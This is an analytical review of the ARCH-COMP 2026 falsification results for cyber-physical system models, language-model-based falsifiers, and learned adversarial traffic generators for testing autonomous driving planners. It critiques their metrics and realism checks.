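ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly" competition for programs that test and verify cyber-physical systems, has compared falsification tools on shared models since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had eight tools. The participants, mostly the tools' developers, agree on the models and requirements, run their tools on their own machines, and submit the inputs that violated each requirement. Most of the searches involve chance, so every tool gets ten trials per requirement, of at most 1,500 simulations each.

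The main scores are the number of trials that found a failure and the average number of simulations those trials took. The average leaves out the trials that found no failure, so a tool that succeeds rarely but quickly can look efficient.

The competition has two input formats. In the free format, participants choose how to build the input signal, such as a throttle curve. In the fixed format, the signal is a series of steps, for example a throttle that holds one value for at least five seconds before jumping to another.

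### The models

| Model | What the search controls | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission (AT) | Throttle and brake | Speed stays below 120 for 20 s (AT1) |
| Engine fuel control (AFC) | Throttle and engine speed | The error in the air-fuel ratio stays below 0.007 from 11 s on (AFC29) |
| Levitating magnet with a neural-network controller (NN) | The magnet's target position | A magnet that is off target returns within 2 s and stays there for 1 s |
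| Chasing cars (CC) | Throttle and brake of the first of five cars | The gap between the fourth and fifth cars never exceeds 40 (CC1) |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Initial roll, pitch and yaw | Altitude stays above zero for 15 s |
| Steam condenser with a neural-network controller (SC) | One input between 3.99 and 4.01 | Pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s |
| Pacemaker (PM) | The desired minimum heart rate | The pacemaker paces at least 8 and at most 15 times in 10 s |
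| Five synthetic models (SB) | One or two signals between 0 and 1 | The output stays below 20 for 24 s (SB1) |

None of these models includes streets, cameras or pedestrians. The closest to traffic is the chasing-cars model, in which four cars follow the first according to a fixed rule.

### Random sampling against the tools

For comparison, Khandait and colleagues also list results for uniform random sampling, which draws inputs without learning from earlier runs. In the fixed format, it broke 15 requirements in all ten trials, often within a few dozen simulations. These included every transmission requirement except AT1. The table shows selected fixed-format results. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

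| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) |
| AT2: engine speed | 10 (19) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) |
| AT6b: speed when engine speed is low | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) |
| CC2: gap opens to 15 regularly | 10 (12) | 10 (84) | 10 (4) | 0 |
| CC4: gap stays at 8 or more for 5 s, regularly | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) |
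| CC5: gaps between two pairs of cars | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) |
| CCx: all gaps stay above 7.5 | 6 (397) | 3 (47) | 10 (40) | 10 (102) |

A developer who tested a tool only on AT2, CC2 and CC5 could report a perfect record that random guessing would match. ForeSee, the tree-search tool built for the scale problem, never falsified CC2, although random sampling did so in about 12 tries. The averages for CCx are misleading because ATheNA's 47 simulations look better than random sampling's 397, even though ATheNA failed in seven of ten trials.

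Random sampling found no violations of AT1, CC4 or two of the three fuel-control requirements (AFC27 and AFC33). Violating AT1 requires keeping the throttle almost fully open for nearly 20 seconds, and random sampling seldom produces several high throttle values in a row with hardly any braking. None of the 15,000 random drives (ten trials of 1,500 simulations) violated AT1. By the formula used for fatality-free miles, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 5,000 drives sampled this way would violate it.

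To violate CC4, a search must make the gap between the last two cars drop below 8 at least once in every five-second stretch for 35 seconds, which a single extreme input does not do.

The developers' choice of input format, which determines the throttle curves considered, can affect the result more than the choice of tool. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation in one of ten trials with the free format and in all ten with the fixed format, where it took about 20 simulations. For AT54, the same rule for fourth gear, it found violations in three trials with the free format and ten with the fixed format.

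CRLFal, new in 2026, has the best figures in the table. It trains a reinforcement-learning agent that picks the next piece of the input after seeing the run so far. The agent gets rewards during each run, not only at the end, based on a monitor's calculation of how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation. CRLFal's developers allowed 100 simulations per trial instead of 1,500, which makes its ten out of ten on AT1 more impressive but also means its averages could not have exceeded 100. They submitted results only for the transmission and the chasing cars.

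Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and one reason to agree with them is the way developers set up their tools. FlexiFal's team, for example, used trial and error to find the smallest initial dataset with which the search still succeeded, so its simulation counts come from a tool already adjusted to the problem.

ATheNA guides simulated annealing with a weighted average of the robustness value and a second score that an engineer writes by hand. Its developers wrote a score for every requirement by reverse-engineering the model. For AT1, the score rewards a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and a low brake in the first 25, but ATheNA still never falsified the requirement. For AT51, it rewards throttle settings near 35%, 0% and 50% together with heavy braking, and the robustness value has a weight of zero. The rules ask participants not to build knowledge of the solution into their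 input configurations, whereas ATheNA builds it into the objective. The team describes this openly, and in industry it makes sense for engineers to use what they know about the model.

### Checking the submitted counterexamples

Until 2021 the competition accepted each tool's reported results without checking them. The *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* introduced independent validation to catch technical errors, and this uncovered several in its first year. The validation checks whether the submitted input lies within the permitted ranges, whether it breaks the requirement, and whether the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues stress that they found no sign of cheating.

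FalCAuN, the automata-learning tool, samples the signals only every two seconds for the transmission and every five for the chasing cars. Suppose a requirement says the speed must reach 100 at some point, and the car touches 100 briefly between two samples. FalCAuN then reports a violation, but the validator, which evaluates the requirement on the full signal, finds none. The problem affects requirements containing "eventually", such as CC4. FalCAuN reported ten successes out of ten on CC4 in the free format, but the validator did not confirm all of them. The coarse sampling had produced false alarms, which could be caught because the full signal was available for checking.

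The AFC27 requirement applies only when the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO had found inputs just under this limit, but exporting them to a text file rounded them up to exactly 61.2, because the organisers had restricted the precision to keep the files small. The validator then rejected the inputs as out of range. Khandait and colleagues conclude that both sides were correct.

In the third case, the validator seems to be at fault. In the 2025 edition, it rejected several counterexamples for the levitating magnet that people found to be genuine when they inspected them by hand (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). The validator's developer had left the competition, and nobody had time to debug it. The 2026 edition still lists the magnet results as unconfirmed, and the validator does not yet cover the F-16 or the synthetic models.

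### Estimates of the failures that remain

Part-X, which divides the input space into regions and estimates how much of it violates the requirement, was the only entry to attach probabilities to its results. It violated the AT1 requirement in all ten trials, after about 30 simulations in the fixed format. Its 95% interval for the violating share of the input space ran from zero to 0.056%. This is consistent with the 15,000 random drives that produced no violation.

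Other rows are hard to believe. On the F-16, Part-X found no failure and gave zero as its upper limit on the share of inputs that fail. Every other entry reported a failure in all ten trials. One of these used a different optimiser from Part-X's own toolbox, Ψ-TaLiRo, and needed 123 simulations on average. The difference between the free and fixed formats can't explain the disagreement, because the only inputs are the aircraft's three starting angles. The validator did not check the F-16 counterexamples, so the other entries could share a mistake. On AT52 in the fixed format, Part-X broke the requirement in every trial but still gave an upper limit of zero. Random sampling took 74 simulations on average to break it, which suggests that roughly 1% of inputs fail.

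The error for AFC27 is in the opposite direction. Part-X estimated that 59% to 73% of all inputs violate this requirement, but random sampling found no violations in ten trials, and the validator confirmed none of Part-X's ten counterexamples.

Khandait and colleagues did not analyze these figures in depth, so the cause is unclear. Rounding of very small numbers might explain some of the zeros, but hardly the result for AT52. An engineer who trusted the F-16 interval would have concluded that the controller never lets the aircraft hit the ground, although other tools easily found crashes on the same model.

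Even a dozen failed searches would be weak evidence that a system meets its requirement. In 2026, no participant that tried the steam condenser found a violation. A year earlier FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had violated the same requirement in all ten trials after about 45 simulations. FReaK fits a linear approximation to the system's behaviour, solves for the input that brings the approximation closest to a violation, tries that input in the real model, and refits.

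### Language models as search engines

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier, a tool that replaces the optimiser with a language model. Each proposal the model makes, including the first, requires one simulation, and no outside routine ranks the proposals or picks the best.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested which information helps by trying four versions of the prompt with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The first version gives only numbered input dimensions and the robustness values of past runs. The second adds the formula and the names of the signals, such as "throttle" and "speed". The third also lists output signal values at several moments in each run. The fourth adds the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness value. Cells again show successful trials out of ten and the average number of simulations, here with a limit of 100.

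| Requirement | Scores only | With formula and names | With output values | With critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6a | 7 (42.6) | 9 (33.9) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (9.7) |
| CC1 | 10 (11.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| CC5 | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |

The names are almost enough to solve AT1, because they reveal the answer. AT6a is less obvious. It requires that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first four. To violate it, the car must accelerate early while keeping the engine speed low, and results from earlier attempts help the search find such a case. On CC5, which nests several time operators, the small model did better when given no information about the problem.

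The main comparison used GPT-5 mini, a larger model, with high reasoning effort, on 21 requirements in the free format. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked LLM-Falsifier against the 2025 competitors, first by number of successful trials and then by average number of simulations. It came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements (AT1, AT2, CC1, CC2, the F-16, and a variant of the magnet requirement called NNx), it found a violation with its first simulation in every run, which a numerical optimiser could do only by luck.

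FReaK was LLM-Falsifier's strongest rival on 20 of the 21 requirements, and the gaps were often small. On AT6c, for example, LLM-Falsifier averaged 4.8 simulations and FReaK 5.9. FReaK also broke all 21 requirements in all ten trials. LLM-Falsifier never broke the two gear requirements, AT51 and AT54, or the steam condenser's requirement. It broke the standard magnet requirement once in ten trials and never broke a looser variant, which is harder to violate because it allows the magnet a larger error. LLM-Falsifier's limit of 100 simulations, which the team set to save money, may explain some of these failures. The failures on AT51 and AT54 are better explained by the fact that gears are whole numbers, so the robustness value stays flat and gives the language model no sign of progress.

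The random-sampling column in the same comparison incorrectly shows zero successes on four requirements (the F-16, the steam condenser and the two magnet variants). Khandait and colleagues state in the 2025 report that nobody had run random sampling on those four, so any advantage LLM-Falsifier has over random sampling on them is unmeasured.

A search that uses fewer simulations can still take longer. With GPT-5 mini, each round on the transmission took about 82 seconds, enough time for a simple, fast model to finish many random drives. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues recommend their method mainly where simulations take a lot of computation, as they do in detailed driving simulators.

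GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition, follows a similar design with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. The model returns up to eight candidate inputs at a time, and a filter removes any that break the input limits or repeat an earlier test. Only the inputs that are simulated count towards the 1,500-simulation limit. GLLMPro broke AT1 with its first simulation in all ten trials. On average, it needed 1.3 simulations to break AFC27, which random sampling never broke, and 4.8 to break the pacemaker requirement.

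On some other requirements, GLLMPro did worse than random sampling. It falsified CC5 in seven of ten trials, after about 250 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after 37. On AT54 it took 161 simulations, compared with 48 for random sampling. It also failed to falsify AT6b in one trial and AT6c in two, while random sampling falsified both every time. As Khandait and colleagues describe it, GLLMPro's prompt includes the requirement and the history of robustness values but no output signals or critical times. Its failures on AT6b and AT6c without these details would fit the ablation above, where the AT6 requirements gained most from them, though the two studies also differ in input format and model.

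### Could the models have seen the answers?

The benchmark transmission model and its requirements date from 2015, and every competition report since then is available online. The recent reports print the formulas and ATheNA's hand-written recipes, so a language model trained on them could have learned that AT1 fails with a high throttle and no brake. Neither Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues nor Khandait and colleagues discuss whether this happened.

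The ablation can't show whether a model is reasoning about cars or recognising a familiar problem, because naming the signals allows both, and either would reduce the number of simulations from 25 to about one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined the written reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, which concluded from the formula that it needed high throttle and low brake. This is what one would expect from reasoning about cars, but they caution that it is not direct evidence about GPT-5 mini.

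Some results are evidence against simple recall. LLM-Falsifier failed on AT51 every time, even though ATheNA's published recipe for that benchmark gives the throttle settings almost directly. GPT-5 nano falsified NNx on the first simulation even with the most minimal prompt, which contained no names or formula to recognise or reason about. The most likely explanation is that the numbers a language model offers by default happen to fall in the failing region.

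A better test would rename the signals, or change the model so that the published recipe no longer works, and check whether the advantage remains. GLLMPro's prompts kept the benchmark's original signal names. Until someone runs such a test, the first-try successes on AT1 and its neighbours are a poor guide to how well a language model would do on a company's unpublished driving software.

### The model as the only reference

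The competition does not compare its models with the machines they represent. The validator confirms only that a counterexample causes a failure in the agreed model. If the transmission model computed the wrong speed at full throttle, every tool would search that faulty model, and the validator would still confirm the results. A high score therefore shows that a tool is good at finding failures in a given simulator, but it does not measure the reality gap.

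Language models bring a little outside knowledge, such as that more throttle makes a car go faster. If a faulty simulator slowed the car down instead, the model's first guess would fail in a way that might make a tester suspicious. Neither team uses its tool this way, and general knowledge of cars is far too coarse to reveal a top-speed error of 0.3, which would be enough to reverse the verdict on AT1.

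The program FalBenchGen made the five synthetic models by training each one on input and output signals that satisfy a chosen formula. The models represent no vehicle or device, but the competition can score them in the same way as the transmission and the F-16, so the scores depend little on whether a model represents anything real.

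## Experiments with learned adversarial traffic

The searches in the competition mostly chose pedal positions, steering targets or starting angles. Testing driving software in traffic requires an adversary that controls other road users, such as a pedestrian at the kerb or a driver in the next lane. Such an adversary can easily cause crashes, for example by steering a car straight into the ego vehicle at full speed, but these crashes reveal little about the driving software. Researchers who train adversaries therefore spend most of their effort restricting them to behaviour that real road users might show and that good driving software could handle safely.

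### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, where falsification accepts any failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which the failure was a near mid-air collision. The argument for it is that no system can avoid every failure in a random environment, so testers need to know which ones to expect. In the notation of the survey by Corso and colleagues, the problem is

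$$\max_{x}\ p(x) \quad \text{subject to } x \text{ causing a failure}$$

where $x$ is the whole series of disturbances and $p(x)$ is its likelihood in the real environment, according to a model that comes from experts or from data.

The method turns this into a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the agent is the adversary and its actions are the disturbances. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), the simulator is a black box that returns only whether a failure has occurred and how likely the latest step was. That is enough, because the likelihood of a run is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

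$$\log p(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

The adversary's reward can therefore be $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Among the runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that a pedestrian's sideways movement at each step follows a normal distribution. A deviation of $z$ standard deviations then reduces the adversary's reward by $z^2/2$. One leap of three standard deviations reduces it by 4.5, while four steps of one standard deviation reduce it by 2 in total. If both cause a collision, the adversary learns to make the pedestrian drift into the car's path rather than leap.

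In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. They compared Monte Carlo tree search, which favours the branches that have produced the best results so far, with deep reinforcement learning, in which the adversary's policy is a neural network. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator. Lee also describes a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to compare a new software release with the old one.

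A likelihood reward can favor crashes that no software could prevent. For example, a pedestrian who steps out just in front of the bumper needs only one unusual step to cause a crash. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and keeps finding the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures.

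### The objective of later generators

Later generators usually start from recorded traffic, pick a vehicle near the ego vehicle and change what it does. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, write many of these methods as one problem, in which the program adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a recorded trajectory $\tau_{\log}$. With a separate condition for avoidability, the problem is

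$$\max_{\delta}\ w_{\text{adv}}\,A(\tau) - w_{\text{real}}\,D(\tau) \quad \text{subject to } V(\tau) \le 0, \qquad \tau = \tau_{\log} + \delta$$

The adversarial term $A$ grows as the new trajectory comes closer to causing a collision. The realism term $D$ grows as the trajectory differs more from recorded driving. The feasibility term $V$ is at most zero when the ego vehicle could still avoid the collision. Few generators include all three terms. Here "feasible" means that the ego vehicle can avoid the collision, but Nie and colleagues use it for trajectories that stay on the road.

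The first two terms follow from Bayes' theorem, as Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, show for a single move $m$ by the adversary:

$$P(m \mid \text{collision}) \propto P(\text{collision} \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Taking logarithms gives an adversarial term plus a realism term, $\log P(m)$. The realism term plays the same role as the disturbance likelihood in adaptive stress testing, but is computed by a model trained on recordings.

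### Trajectory optimisation

AdvSim (2021), KING (2022) and STRIVE (2022) represent the other vehicles' paths as numbers and adjust them. AdvSim treats the driving software as a black box. It perturbs a path, runs the software, and uses the outcome to choose the next perturbation. KING instead differentiates through the equations of vehicle motion to calculate which small changes in the other vehicles' motion would make a crash more likely, applies those changes, and repeats.

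Moving trajectory points freely can produce paths that nobody would drive, and Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticize AdvSim for this in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*. STRIVE avoids much of this problem by first training a model of how several vehicles move together. The model turns a short list of numbers into trajectories for every vehicle in the scene, and STRIVE adjusts those numbers instead of the trajectories. When it pushes one car towards the ego vehicle, the others shift as they would in traffic. Pal and colleagues criticize STRIVE for giving testers little control over the kind of scenario it produces and for working in an open loop. These methods now appear mostly as baselines for newer ones.

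### Guided diffusion

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded trajectories and the model learns to recover the originals. It can then generate new traffic by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in steps. *Guidance* pushes the result in a chosen direction at some of these steps, without retraining the model. Pal and colleagues write the target as

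$$p(\tau) \propto q(\tau)\,e^{-\beta E(\tau)}$$

where $q$ is the distribution of traffic that the model has learned, $E$ is an "energy" that is low for the behaviour the tester wants, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push.

They trained their model on nuPlan, a planning benchmark with 1,500 hours of human driving, and used it to control both the ego vehicle and an adversary. For a cut-in, the energy is the adversary's average squared distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. For braking, the energy penalises the adversary's progress beyond a gradually slowing schedule. At junctions they use the time to collision, but minimising it directly aimed the adversary at the ego vehicle's current position and often caused abrupt or unavoidable crashes. They therefore compare the adversary's position at step $k$ with the ego vehicle's at the later step $k+\ell$, so that the adversary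 heads for where the ego vehicle will be.

The team attacked two planners, the existing Diffusion Planner and their own variant of it, with a combined cut-in and braking manoeuvre. Compared with the same 25 scenes without an adversary, collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 4% to 23% for Diffusion Planner and from 4% to 26% for the variant. The overall nuPlan score, out of 100, fell from 80.5 to 67.3 for Diffusion Planner and from 84.7 to 54.0 for the variant, which therefore scored higher in ordinary traffic but lower under attack. In the cut-in and braking scenes the team examined closely, both planners braked without trying to steer around the obstacle.

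The team chose the 25 scenes by hand from a set of 1,118. They fixed the criteria before testing either planner but acknowledge that they can't rule out selection bias. The planners' collision rates also differed by only three percentage points, and a single scene accounts for four. To assess realism, the team measured how far the adversary's speed, jerk and acceleration departed from normal driving. The deviations were 0.38 and 0.36, similar to those of SafeSim, an earlier generator that also uses guided diffusion.

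*End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested guided diffusion in CARLA against four driving systems. The guidance steers towards a collision only when the two vehicles are already close. Against PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with privileged information from the simulator, it raised collisions from 5.68 to 20.77 per kilometre. The first figure is supposed to describe ordinary traffic, but it amounts to a crash about every 180 metres.

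Their evidence on realism is weak too. CARLA comes with no recorded human driving to compare with, so two of their three realism measures test whether the speeds and accelerations follow a bell curve. Realistic city traffic is unlikely to fit a bell curve well, because many cars are stationary at any moment. The realism scores also cover only the version without collision guidance.

### Token resampling

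SaFeR, the generator of Cui and colleagues, works somewhat like a language model that writes a sentence one word at a time. Its "words", or tokens, are combinations of 63 accelerations and 63 turning rates, which gives 3,969 possible moves. It chooses the adversary's next move twice a second:

1. A network trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, gives each possible move a probability.
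2. SaFeR keeps the 20 most probable moves and discards the rest.
3. For each remaining move, a bicycle model calculates where the adversary would end up, and a second network estimates whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision.
4. Among the moves that leave a way out, SaFeR picks the one that ends nearest the ego vehicle. If no move leaves a way out, it picks the one that the second network rates as least bad.

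The second network approximates

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is −1 while the two vehicles are more than a small threshold distance apart and 16 once they are closer. The maximum finds the worst moment of a run, and the minimum takes the best driving policy $\pi$ available from state $s$. If the result is zero or less, some way of driving avoids the collision. Nobody can try every policy, so Cui and colleagues trained the network on 300,000 simulated interactions to estimate what the best one would achieve.

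They tested SaFeR on 1,000 scenes from the Waymo data and 1,000 from nuPlan. To measure the *collision rate*, they had the ego vehicle replay its recorded path without reacting. To measure the *solution rate*, they let Diffusion Planner drive and counted the scenes it survived. The last column shows how far the adversary's speeds differ from the recorded ones, with zero meaning no difference. These are the Waymo results:

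| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate | Difference in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS (trajectory optimisation) | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 |
| FREA (feasibility-guided) | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 |
| SafeSim (guided diffusion) | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 |
| ADV-BMT (generates scenes in reverse) | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |

Without the feasibility check, SaFeR's collision rate rose to 82.7% and its solution rate fell to 52.7%. The check lowered the collision rate by about seven points and made a third more of the scenes survivable.

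### Steering between realistic and aggressive

A generator trained with fixed weights $w_{\text{adv}}$ and $w_{\text{real}}$ makes one compromise between danger and realism, so a tester who wants a different compromise has to retrain it. SAGE, a generator by Nie and colleagues, lets the tester choose the compromise after training. It uses *preference alignment*, a method for training language models on pairs of answers in which one is better.

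SAGE starts with a pretrained model that proposes a group of trajectories for the adversary. A trajectory that stays on the road always beats one that leaves it. Between two that stay on the road, the one with the higher mix of danger and realism wins, provided the difference is large enough to matter. Training raises the probability of the winners relative to the losers. Nie and colleagues do this twice, once with a mix that favours danger and once with a mix that favours realism, which gives two sets of network weights, $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ and $\theta_{\text{real}}$. At test time they blend the two:

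$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

The two networks can be averaged because both come from the same pretrained model and remain close to it; averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a model that doesn't work. Nie and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the averaged model can be than a purpose-trained one, assuming the rewards are smooth and strongly concave around the two solutions. In their experiments, the collision rate rose smoothly as they raised the adversarial weight.

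Keeping the road boundary rule outside the mix mattered because, without the rule, the model learned to reach the ego vehicle by taking shortcuts off the road.

The experiments used Waymo recordings in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two types of ego vehicle, one replaying its recording and the other driven by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The last column is a penalty for crossing road lines, measured in the attacks on the replaying vehicle.

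| Generator | Success against replay | Success against learned policy | Line-crossing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 65.6% | 7.7 |
| CAT (picks from sampled trajectories) | 94.9% | 30.3% | 9.1 |
| KING | 40.9% | 19.1% | 6.1 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.9 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.9 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.1 |

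An attack's success against a car that can't react is a poor predictor of its success against one that can. At full adversarial weight, SAGE hit the replaying car in three quarters of the scenes and the learned policy in just over a quarter. At half weight, its success rate against the learned policy was only 2.5 points higher than with no adversarial weight. The rule and CAT had higher success rates, but they drove across lines seven or eight times as much.

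The scenes were also useful for training. A policy trained against SAGE crashed in 31% of scenes generated by CAT, compared with 45% for a policy trained only on recorded traffic and 30% for one trained against CAT itself.

### Language models that write the scene

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents SCENGE, a system that starts from a sentence describing a harmless scene, such as a car driving round a corner. SCENGE retrieves relevant entries from a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of pre-crash situation. A language model uses these entries to invent one dangerous road user, and the system turns the model's description into a Scenic program that runs in CARLA.

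A second stage picks the four of ten background vehicles whose movements seem most relevant to the ego vehicle and the adversary. It then alters 60% of each one's path by trajectory optimisation, with terms that move the vehicle closer to the ego vehicle, place it in the line of sight between the ego vehicle and the adversary, and keep its motion smooth. In one resulting scene, a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked truck while a car in the next lane blocks the ego vehicle's escape. Altering six vehicles worked less well than altering two, perhaps because the disorder made the ego vehicle drive cautiously.

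Liu and colleagues attacked three policies trained by reinforcement learning, using 800 scenarios per generator. On average, the policies crashed in 82.0% of SCENGE's scenarios. The reported gain of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points between this rate and the mean of five baselines, some of them weak. AdvSim reached 41.7%. ChatScene, an earlier generator that uses a language model, was the strongest baseline at 75.1%, about seven points below SCENGE.

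To test realism, they showed videos of the scenes to 30 licensed drivers, who rated them 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility. They report no ratings of the baselines' scenes or of recorded traffic, so the score is hard to interpret.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCASim*, built a similar pipeline from recorded traffic at urban junctions. A language model (DeepSeek-V3) writes a structured description of the scene, the pipeline converts it into code for the simple simulator highway-env, and reinforcement learning trains the adversarial vehicle. Against an ego vehicle that had not trained against it, the adversary caused collisions in 70.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for an earlier method that combined reinforcement learning with a model of human driving. Zhang and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained the ego vehicle to avoid it, which reduced collisions to 39.9% of runs. They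 assess realism by how smooth the paths are and by the distributions of time gaps between vehicles. They list the simulator's simple kinematics and lack of realistic sensors as limitations.

### Dense reinforcement learning and the crash rate

A generator that makes dangerous behaviour common can find crashes quickly, but its crash rate can't be used to estimate safety on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained adversarial traffic whose results can be converted into a crash rate for ordinary driving.

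The conversion uses *importance sampling*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a traffic situation in normal driving and $q(x)$ its probability when the adversary is active. Then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} p(x) = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

so a tester can sample situations from $q$, count each crash with the *importance weight* $p(x)/q(x)$, and divide by the number of runs. The average of this estimate over many repetitions is the true crash rate under $p$, which is what statisticians mean by *unbiased*. It requires $q$ to give some probability to every situation that can cause a crash under $p$.

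In a hypothetical example, a hard cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car crashes in a tenth of these cut-ins and at no other time, so the true rate is one crash per 100,000 encounters. The adversary makes a cut-in happen in half of all encounters, so each cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 encounters there are about 50 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need around 5.3 million encounters to reach the same precision, about 5,000 times as many.

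Long drives make the weighted average less reliable. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at every moment, so small departures from normal behaviour compound. If an adversary changes the odds by 1% at each of 1,000 moments, the product can shrink to 0.00004, and a handful of drives with large weights then dominate the average. The adversary therefore has to behave normally nearly all the time and intervene only at safety-critical moments. This is difficult to learn because almost every moment of a recorded drive has nothing to do with a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the moments that were not safety-critical from the training process and joined up the rest, which is why the method is called "dense" reinforcement learning.

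"Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" (Feng et al., 2023) reports that its trained traffic sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The experiments also included augmented-reality tests, in which a physical automated vehicle drove on highway and urban test tracks while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. Using a real car avoids errors from simulating its tyres and brakes.

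Like any sampled failure rate, the estimate holds only under its assumed distribution, the model $p$ of normal driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as they do under $p$, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate.

### Are the collisions avoidable?

Critics of adversarial generation say it wastes engineers' time because many of the crashes it produces are unavoidable or implausible. SaFeR's solution rate drops without its feasibility check, which supports this criticism, as do SAGE's off-road shortcuts. Feasibility and realism terms address the problem and clearly help, but the measurements behind them are less solid than they look.

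ADV-BMT's 32.4% solution rate is only a lower bound on the share of avoidable scenes, because Diffusion Planner may fail a scene by driving badly even when a collision could be avoided. Pal and colleagues found that it brakes where it might have steered. The solution rate therefore doesn't support Cui and colleagues' conclusion that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable. Diffusion Planner also drove the ego vehicle in a third of the interactions that trained SaFeR's feasibility network, which gave SaFeR an advantage when the same planner was used to evaluate the results.

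A high solution rate also means few failures. Diffusion Planner solved 86.5% of SaFeR's scenes, so a team testing that planner would get failures only from the other 13.5%, and nobody knows whether those failures were avoidable.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler check, keeping a scene for their library only when the trained ego vehicle has avoided the adversary. Unlike a network's estimate, a successful escape proves that the crash was avoidable, at least in the simulator. However, the rule also discards avoidable scenes that their policy couldn't handle. Pal and colleagues count only collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault, which addresses blame more than avoidability.

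All these checks rely on the simulator to determine what the ego vehicle can do. In the wet-road example, a feasibility check that assumed dry asphalt would classify an obstacle 20 metres ahead as avoidable, although the real car cannot stop in time. If the real car crashed, the engineers would blame the software for a crash that no braking could have prevented. If the check instead underestimated friction, it would discard valid tests as impossible.

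### Research planners and commercial software

Nearly all the planners in these experiments are research models, many with public code, rather than companies' driving systems. Generators that treat the planner as a black box could in principle attack any system, because they only need to observe how it drives. It is unclear how many failures they would find in a company's system, because the collision rate depends on the planner as well as the generator.

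The effect of SCENGE's adversarial scenarios depended heavily on the driving system tested. Three reinforcement-learning policies crashed in 82% of the scenarios. Liu and colleagues also tested LMDrive, a large vision-language model that drives from cameras and lidar, and its driving score fell only from 87.7 without an adversary to 80.4 with the full attack. Crash rate and driving score are different measures, but the small drop suggests that LMDrive crashed much less often than the other three. A mature commercial system might well be affected even less.

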